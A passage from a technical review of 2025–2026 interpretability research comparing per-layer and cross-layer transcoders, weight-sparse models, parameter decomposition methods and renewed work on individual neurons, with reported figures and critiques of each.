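where |d_1| to |d_N| are the lengths of the directions it writes at N layers. A feature with an activation of 1 that writes a direction of length 1 at four layers costs √4, or 2. Four separate features that each do this at one layer cost 4. With a TopK transcoder, which simply limits the number of active features, the extra directions cost nothing. So once an early feature is active, it is cheap to let it do the work of later ones as well.

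Lookup tables are easy with only 16 inputs but may be impractical for a language model, so the team also looked for signs of shortcuts in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. A per-layer transcoder trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 made with a public CLT, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the direct contribution to the top answer. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across layers.

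Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma 2 correctly completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT License (a standard software license), with "sell". A per-layer graph suggested that Gemma combined features for the word "sell" with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and in none of 20 control texts. Weakening the verb features changed the answer to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to them and suggested that Gemma had memorized the text.

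Nobody knows which account is right. The verb features can clearly influence Gemma, but the team acknowledges that Gemma might use a lookup table in this case. If so, the per-layer graph is the wrong one, because it includes a step that Gemma doesn't perform.

One commenter on the post saw the license example as a single missing feature. The team replied that the training penalty makes such omissions likely. Another commenter cared about unfaithful graphs only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. The team liked the idea but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still use different steps. Both concerns are reasonable for safety work, since a wrong prediction is a practical failure and a missing intermediate step could be what an auditor is looking for.

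The team thinks the most promising quick fix is to penalize each layer's direction separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 2. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow short skips.

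Switching to per-layer transcoders also has a drawback. In the joint report's tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, CLTs got better replacement scores, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. But the replacement score cannot settle the argument, because it only measures whether influence can be traced back to the input, which is also true of a shortcut from the input to the answer.

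Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared how a small change in the input to an MLP in Gemma 3 affected the MLP and its per-layer transcoder. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also examined two public CLTs and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. They call this evidence preliminary and did not compare the effects of larger interventions.

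### Stable features and reliable labels

Retraining changes a transcoder's features much as it changes those of a sparse autoencoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Paulo and Belrose's test to per-layer transcoders for one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in a second transcoder trained from different random weights. About 9,800 features were stable in a transcoder with about 32,000 features (roughly 30 percent), compared with 22,000 in one with about 1 million (roughly 2 percent).

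Stable features are active more often than most, but in the larger transcoder they accounted for only 14 percent of all activations. Two graphs of the same prompt could therefore have few features in common at this layer. About half of the stable features closely matched a single MLP neuron. These figures come from TopK transcoders in one layer of one model. In JumpReLU transcoders, many features reappeared without matching a neuron, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study what those features were.

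More encouragingly, language models may be able to take over the manual work of grouping and labeling features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested this on 15 Neuronpedia graphs that people had already annotated. Another model then judged the groups on a feature-detection test in which guessing would score 10 percent. The human groups scored 66.6 percent and the automated groups scored 93.4 percent. Some of the gap came from the number of features each method included. When the automated method grouped about as many features as people had, and skipped a final round of refinement, it scored 82.1 percent.

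On a second test, which used texts instead of features, the human and automated groups scored about the same, at 81.8 and 83.2 percent. So automation can probably remove one of the method's bottlenecks. But these tests measure whether labels fit the features, and a well-labeled graph can still leave out a step in the model's computation.

### The largest models and the cost

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 appears to be the largest open model with a published transcoder graph. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described their work on it as the largest feature-circuit study of open models so far. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced a circuit in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder.

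Once transcoders exist, the method takes little compute. Making a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. All of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments would take about a day on one high-end GPU and require 3 terabytes of disk space.

Training the transcoders takes much more compute. Hanna and Ameisen describe the Qwen transcoders, which have 163,840 features per layer, but do not say how much compute their training took. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, *CLT-Forge* trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3,844 chip-hours, about 28 times as many, for a CLT with 5 million features on a 9-billion-parameter model.

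CLTs grow especially large in deep models, because each feature needs a separate set of weights for every layer it writes to. A 40-layer model needs 820 blocks of these weights, compared with 40 for a per-layer transcoder. Storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers keep only a small, changing sample.

Transcoders are also hard to apply to the best open models, most of which are mixture-of-experts models. These contain many separate MLPs and send each token through only a few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons. Because mixture-of-experts layers have so many neurons, they conclude that in practice researchers should not use transcoders on these models.

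## Models trained or decomposed for readable weights

Transcoders replace parts of a model and leave its weights unexplained. Some researchers have instead tried to make the weights readable. A team at OpenAI trains new models in which nearly every weight is zero, and a team at Goodfire splits the weights of an existing model into simple parts. A model uses the same weights on every prompt, so readable weights would come much closer to a complete account of the model than a collection of attribution graphs for individual prompts.

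### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron connects to every channel, or individual number, in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train models whose neurons have only a few connections each. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many channels, so training tends to give each concept its own place.

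Most of the models have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context length of 256 tokens. The team trained them on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, then studied them with 20 tasks it had devised. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string.

A pruning program then searches for the smallest circuit that can do a task. The *nodes* are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has an on-off switch, and switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the general training text. The program adjusts all the switches together to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. The nonzero weights between the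 remaining nodes are the circuit's *edges*.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow from start to finish:

1. The first MLP processes the opening token, a parenthesis followed by a single or double quotation mark. One neuron, the "quote detector", is positive for both marks. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.
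2. A later attention head uses the detector's output as its key. The head's query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's output from the opening mark to the end of the text. A positive value favors a double closing mark, and a negative value favors a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism from the weights alone, without knowing the task. They doubt this for the bracket-counting circuit, whose six channels have 283 edges. Components they left out of their description have another 1,217 edges.

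Across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The team worked through only three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao concedes that randomly picked neurons and connections are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports more encouraging results from tests of single weights in both OpenAI's coding model and a sparse model trained on children's stories.

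Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Larger models therefore offer a better trade-off between capability and readability, at least up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters, where the team had trouble keeping them readable.

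### Whether a pruned circuit belongs to the model

A small circuit is only useful if the model uses it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the pruning. The sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two pronoun tasks, with a weaker advantage on a question-mark task. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then pruned for a task that no sensible model would perform, continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". This produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a circuit that chose the right pronoun.

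Pruning can apparently create a new mechanism from a model's parts by disabling some of them. In one pronoun circuit, a head that attended mostly to the name in the full model attended evenly to all of the text after pruning. In another circuit, a node had switched from its original role to a different one.

The most serious failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every pruning example had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81 percent of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the right pronoun almost no probability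 on same-gender sentences.

Drori replaced disabled nodes with zeros, while OpenAI's team used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but Drori's circuits would then have needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The findings are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. They also don't overturn OpenAI's best result, the bracket-counting circuit. It correctly predicted two mistakes in the full model, which a circuit assembled by pruning would have been unlikely to do.

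### Bridges to ordinary models

Studying a sparse model explains only that model, so Gao and colleagues also tried to link one to an ordinary, or dense, model. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges* that connect it to the dense model before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

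Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also runs hybrids, in which a bridge connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's. Ideally the team would have trained on every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with each layer, so it used only hybrids that switch models once.

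The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models. In the first, one channel in the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark. The researchers took a prompt with a double quote, set this channel to the value it would have for a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that represented whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

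These results show that a concept found in the sparse model can help researchers steer the dense one. They are weak evidence that the two models share a circuit, because changing activations in a suitable direction can alter an answer regardless of which mechanism normally produces it. The team chose both channels by hand and describes the work as preliminary.

### Splitting the weights of an existing model

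*Parameter decomposition* analyzes a trained model without changing how the model works. Braun, Bushnaq and others introduced two versions in 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. A model probably doesn't need all of its weights on every input, so the researchers look for parts of the weights that it uses together on some inputs and doesn't need on others.

A part that spans the whole network takes up as much memory as the network itself. The stochastic method therefore splits each weight matrix W separately into *subcomponents*, the simplest matrices possible. Each has a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. For an activation x,

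W x = (v_1 · x) u_1 + (v_2 · x) u_2 + … + Δ x

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

A second network estimates the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers test these estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays as it is. If g is 0, the number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the model should give the same output whether they remove the subcomponent, weaken it or leave it alone.

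The 2025 methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that were spread across several neurons or layers. They also found the copying heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial copying task. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Its training loss has five terms:

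- *Random reconstruction*: the output should stay the same when m takes random permitted values.
- *Adversarial reconstruction*: it should also stay the same when an optimizer searches for the permitted values that do the most damage.
- *Importance*: as few subcomponents as possible should matter at any token.
- *Frequency*: subcomponents that matter on many tokens incur an extra penalty, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one.
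- *Remainder*: Δ should be small.

The adversarial term addresses the problem Drori found. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look irrelevant in a simple ablation test. An adversary would remove only one and expose the mistake. The adversarial term also rules out a lookup table with a separate subcomponent for every training example, because the subcomponents for other examples would interfere when the adversary left them on.

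### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model trained on ordinary text. They split 24 matrices, leaving out only those that convert tokens into activations and back. The decomposition ended up with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

With every subcomponent fully on and only Δ removed, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, it did as well as the original had after 12 percent. The dictionary for GPT-4 reached 10 percent while replacing only one layer, whereas VPD covers nearly the whole model. But GPT-4 is much larger, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

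The subcomponents avoid one problem with transcoders, whose features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count.

VPD also works on attention layers, which transcoders do not explain. In the second layer, a pair of subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. Researchers who study one head at a time could easily miss a mechanism that several heads share.

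Longer circuits are harder to read. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team found 150 subcomponents needed for this prediction. One chain of them carries information about gender from "princess" to the end of the text, and removing a subcomponent in the last layer changed the model's top answer to "his". The graph of 150 was still incomplete, since adversarial changes to the other subcomponents lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443.

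When the researchers dropped the adversarial test, they found a much smaller graph, with only 14 subcomponents, for predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >". It gave the right answer when they switched off everything else, but failed completely when an adversary chose what to switch off. Some of the simplicity in published circuits may therefore come from weak tests. The 14 do include important steps, since removing two of them from the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

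The full decomposition also fails against a strong enough adversary. The team measured how far the altered predictions diverged from the original ones, where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and about 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny accidental effects from unused parts of the model. But they can't yet say how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

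The researchers also tried editing the model by hand, using an example they picked because it looked easy. One subcomponent was active at the start of emoticons, so they changed the direction it writes to favor the letter "o", which turns a colon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did but caused more changes elsewhere.

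### Larger models and looser tests

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applied parameter decomposition to models with billions of parameters. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), links each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations, similar to a sparse autoencoder feature, and the subcomponent is on only when that feature is active. Training compares the result with the original matrix's output, whereas VPD uses the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

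Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one text from a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They also included a transcoder, treating its features as subcomponents.

| Model | Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
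|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input, first layer | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | MLP output, layer 13 | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Attention output, layer 17 | 57% | 60% | 22% |

VPD scored at or near chance on both larger models. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD barely helped. The researchers who ran this comparison were promoting a rival method, and they tested VPD on single matrices, whereas its designers had decomposed a whole model at once. Even so, the result suggests that VPD's success at 67 million parameters may not carry over to 8 billion.

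ASPD also did better on edits. In Qwen, removing the subcomponents tied to a chosen feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that people can remove unimportant subcomponents in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Those scores measure whether subcomponents have coherent meanings and allow targeted edits, and a method could do well on both without its explanations together giving a correct account of the model. The transcoder's score on Qwen also suggests that some of the improvement comes from studying activations again, which parameter decomposition was meant to move beyond.

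Cao and colleagues fully decomposed only one model, GPT-2 small, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 subcomponents. They used this decomposition to re-examine the indirect-object circuit and found subcomponents for several of its known steps, such as detecting a repeated name. Removing one pair of subcomponents from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from that name. This breaks an explanation based on attention heads into smaller pieces, although the team only partly understood several of the subcomponents.

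### The cost objection and Gao's reply

Nobody in these studies explained a frontier model, so none of this counts as direct traction on frontier models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees no sign that models built to be readable will become efficient enough to train at the frontier. Gao and colleagues largely agree about their own method. They call it "infeasible" to train a readable frontier model this way, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute.

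Much of the inefficiency of training sparse models comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit into such blocks. On an H100, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units manage about 60 trillion. Training also starts with a dense model and computes updates even for weights that will end up as zero, so the final sparsity saves little computation.

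Better engineering could recover some of the efficiency lost to sparsity. Drori's version of the training code ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's in small tests, and Gao and colleagues expect further savings from specialized software and better ways of choosing which weights to keep. But they argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for them, because the wiring needed to route individual weights takes up space that a dense chip would use for arithmetic.

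Parameter decomposition avoids training a new model, so this limit doesn't apply to it. How much compute it would need at scale is less clear. Qwen 3 is about 120 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and published tests have covered only one of its matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving compute by decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text, which would leave its behavior on other text unexplained.

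Gao answers the objection that this approach takes too much compute with a plan to start with a readable GPT-1 and use patterns that recur in its circuits to design a less compute-intensive method for GPT-2. The technical paper describes a possible series of such models up to the level of GPT-3. The existing models are still far from a readable GPT-1, since they handle only short pieces of Python and have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

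The plan depends on small sparse models and large dense ones sharing mechanisms. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of model have trouble with largely the same tokens, but some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so this overlap is weak evidence of shared circuits. Their bracket-counting attack is better evidence, because it also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. A mechanism that compares two curves appears in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which shows that a mechanism can recur in models from different companies. But researchers found it without help from a sparse model, and Gao's argument requires that small models make such discoveries easier.

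It also needs a trustworthy measure of readability. Gao expects to reach an interpretable GPT-1 by designing good metrics and then optimizing models against them. Drori's results show how this could fail, because the pruning program found circuits that scored well on size and task loss but that the model did not use. An adversarial test would catch many of these circuits, but requiring circuits to pass it would also make them larger, as the 150 subcomponents behind "her" suggest.

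Gao and colleagues propose a cheaper experiment that would provide evidence about frontier models sooner. Researchers could train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model on a narrow set of texts, such as ones involving deception or refusal. This would not explain the whole frontier model, but it might show how that model produces a behavior that matters for safety. So far, the bridges have linked four-layer models on tasks about quotation marks and colons.

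## The return to individual neurons in 2026

In 2026, researchers at Transluce (a nonprofit lab), Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship program each published work disputing the assumption that a language model's own MLP neurons are poor units to study. Transcoders, sparse training and parameter decomposition all rest on that assumption. If the new work is right, researchers can trace mechanisms in an existing model without first training a second network, and without the error nodes that hide steps in attribution graphs.

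Researchers had good reasons to move away from studying individual neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how understandable the neurons of a one-layer language model were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an automated project the same year, OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, gives both figures in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

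*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two more reasons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and models seemed to spread facts over many neurons.

### How a gated neuron works

Most current language models use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, which reads the residual stream, x, in two ways and multiplies the results:

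gate = w_gate · x

up = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed direction, w_out, and adds the result to the residual stream. With invented inputs, there are four cases:

| Gate | Up | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
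|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | Large push along w_out |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | Equally large push the opposite way |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost none |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | Almost none |

A strong activation needs an open (positive) gate, and the sign of the second reading determines the direction of the neuron's effect. Strong positive and strong negative activations occur on different inputs and have opposite effects, so they can have separate meanings. Cammarata calls them the neuron's two *poles* and counts them separately. A researcher who pools them may see one neuron with two unrelated roles.

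Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the name "John" more likely, both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does this by adding the reverse of its fixed direction. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

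### Circuits made of neurons

The first of the 2026 works, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether neurons make good building blocks for circuits. It examined how the same Llama model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the plural "managers" is closer to the verb.

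They scored each circuit on faithfulness, using mean ablation, and on completeness, which they defined as the share of the preference for the right verb that remains when the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, about 100 were enough to control the verb, and about 200 scored almost perfectly on both measures.

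Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, and its individual numbers have no special role. The gate acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align a concept with a single neuron. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

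The remaining disadvantage came from how researchers estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, gives noisy results in deep networks and took ten backward passes through the model. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given prompt. With this method, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers used the linear version only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

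They also repeated the city-state-capital study and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. This supports the Haiku result because they found a similar mechanism in another company's model without using a transcoder, which could have introduced the intermediate step.

The agreement test shows that few neurons matter for the choice of verb, but to understand the circuit, a person would still have to work out what each of the 200 does. The test sentences also came from only four templates. RelP holds attention patterns fixed, so, like the first attribution graphs, it can't explain how those patterns form.

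### Whether superposition was ever the right explanation

Cammarata's essay goes further and argues that the field misread the evidence that led it to turn away from neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, and introduced the idea to the field as superposition.

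Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If nothing recovers the car, the network was not storing it there. Cammarata also does not know of another published circuit with the right shape.

The retraining experiments are stronger evidence because they test a prediction of superposition. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, smaller networks should mix more of them. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. Changing only the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable, whereas almost none were interpretable in the original network. Cammarata concludes that faults in the old design, made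 worse by weak tools, caused most of the apparent mixing.

Some of InceptionV1's neurons do seem to have been polysemantic, though. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders could split some of them into cleaner features. This doesn't show why the neurons were polysemantic, because superposition is only one possible cause, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A poorly designed network could have polysemantic neurons for other reasons, and a sparse autoencoder could still split them.

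Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary, and the result depends on the counting rule, because including weaker activations brings in more related material. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

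How many jobs a neuron has depends on which uses count as related. Cammarata describes a pattern called *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs. But an imaginative researcher can connect almost any two uses after the fact. Watching a neuron during training provides a check on this, since the offshoots should appear in a sensible order, but a percentage based on finished neurons doesn't include that check.

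Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects models near full capacity to compress extra features into the residual stream, but not into MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more, since it has to carry what every layer writes. Linsefors also cites Goodfire's parameter decomposition, which found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there were MLP neurons. If the neurons contained many more mechanisms than there were neurons, the decomposition should have found more subcomponents than neurons, provided that it could find them all.

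On this view, clean neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. Cammarata's results are evidence against superposition in neurons, but they would not make the residual stream between the neurons easy to interpret.

### Measuring the neurons of a newer model

Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reports the most detailed published measurements, which come from a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters. Transcoders are impractical for mixture-of-experts models, so a method that works directly on neurons would be valuable even if it were only about as good as transcoders.

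Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. But the Qwen models are open, so outsiders can check the results.

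The first measurement concerns how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the model sends a token through a few experts, which together have 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most neurons are therefore dispensable at any one token, though some of them may be essential at others.

Whether 2.9 percent is small depends on the scale. In a 2024 discussion under Bushnaq's note on sparse autoencoders, Leo Gao supported "looking at the loss drop in terms of effective compute". Neel Nanda agreed with the underlying concern but warned that finding the right scaling curve is "typically quite hard". Their comments predate the neuron work, but they apply to it. Take a model with a loss of 2.0, an irreducible loss of 1.7 and an α of 0.15, the same illustrative values as before. A rise of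 2.9 percent would reduce it to the level of a model trained on about a third of the compute:

(0.358 / 0.3)^(1/0.15) ≈ 3.2

If the irreducible loss were 1.5, the drop in ability would be equivalent to losing about half the compute. Either estimate would be better than the result for the GPT-4 dictionary, where applying the dictionary at a single layer was equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the compute. But the drop would be much larger than one would expect from "2.9 percent".

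A sharper challenge came 18 days after the paper, from a group posting on the forum LessWrong. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire left the model's *shared expert* untouched. The shared expert is a set of neurons that processes every token, whichever experts the router chooses. When the group included these neurons in the count, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, compared with the reported 7.8 percent. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit.

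The group then applied that limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. The total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed at each token rose about twentyfold. The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed smaller increases:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
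|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

To someone trying to explain a whole model, the number of relevant activations matters more than their share of the total. In the largest Gemma 3, they would have to account for 286,000 relevant activations at every token. The fixed limit on the rise in loss may also understate the count for larger models, because the same percentage rise usually represents more lost compute in a better model.

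The way the router sorts tokens may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

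### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's team also examined what the neurons mean. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into *modes*, each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them, and the team tested these descriptions in three ways.

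In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This rules out vague or irrelevant descriptions, but random text is easy to tell apart from passages that make the neuron fire. A description that mentions "places in the American West" might do well for a Colorado neuron, because few random passages concern other western states such as Utah. The judge would also produce many false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is 95 percent accurate both on those passages and on the rest, it will find 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 4,995 others.

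The simulation test is harder and more relevant to the ambitious goal. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. The team replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had estimated token by token from the description, and this repaired 73 percent of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. If removal raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008, then 73 percent would mean an improvement of about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total damage.

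This resembles the strictest test on Gao's list, but that test would apply to the whole explanation at once. Goodfire's figure concerns the damage from removing a single neuron. Small errors in thousands of simulated neurons could add up, as they do across the layers of a replacement model.

Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text intended to activate the neurons. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. It is less clear what neurons do between those percentiles.

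### What neurons contribute to the output

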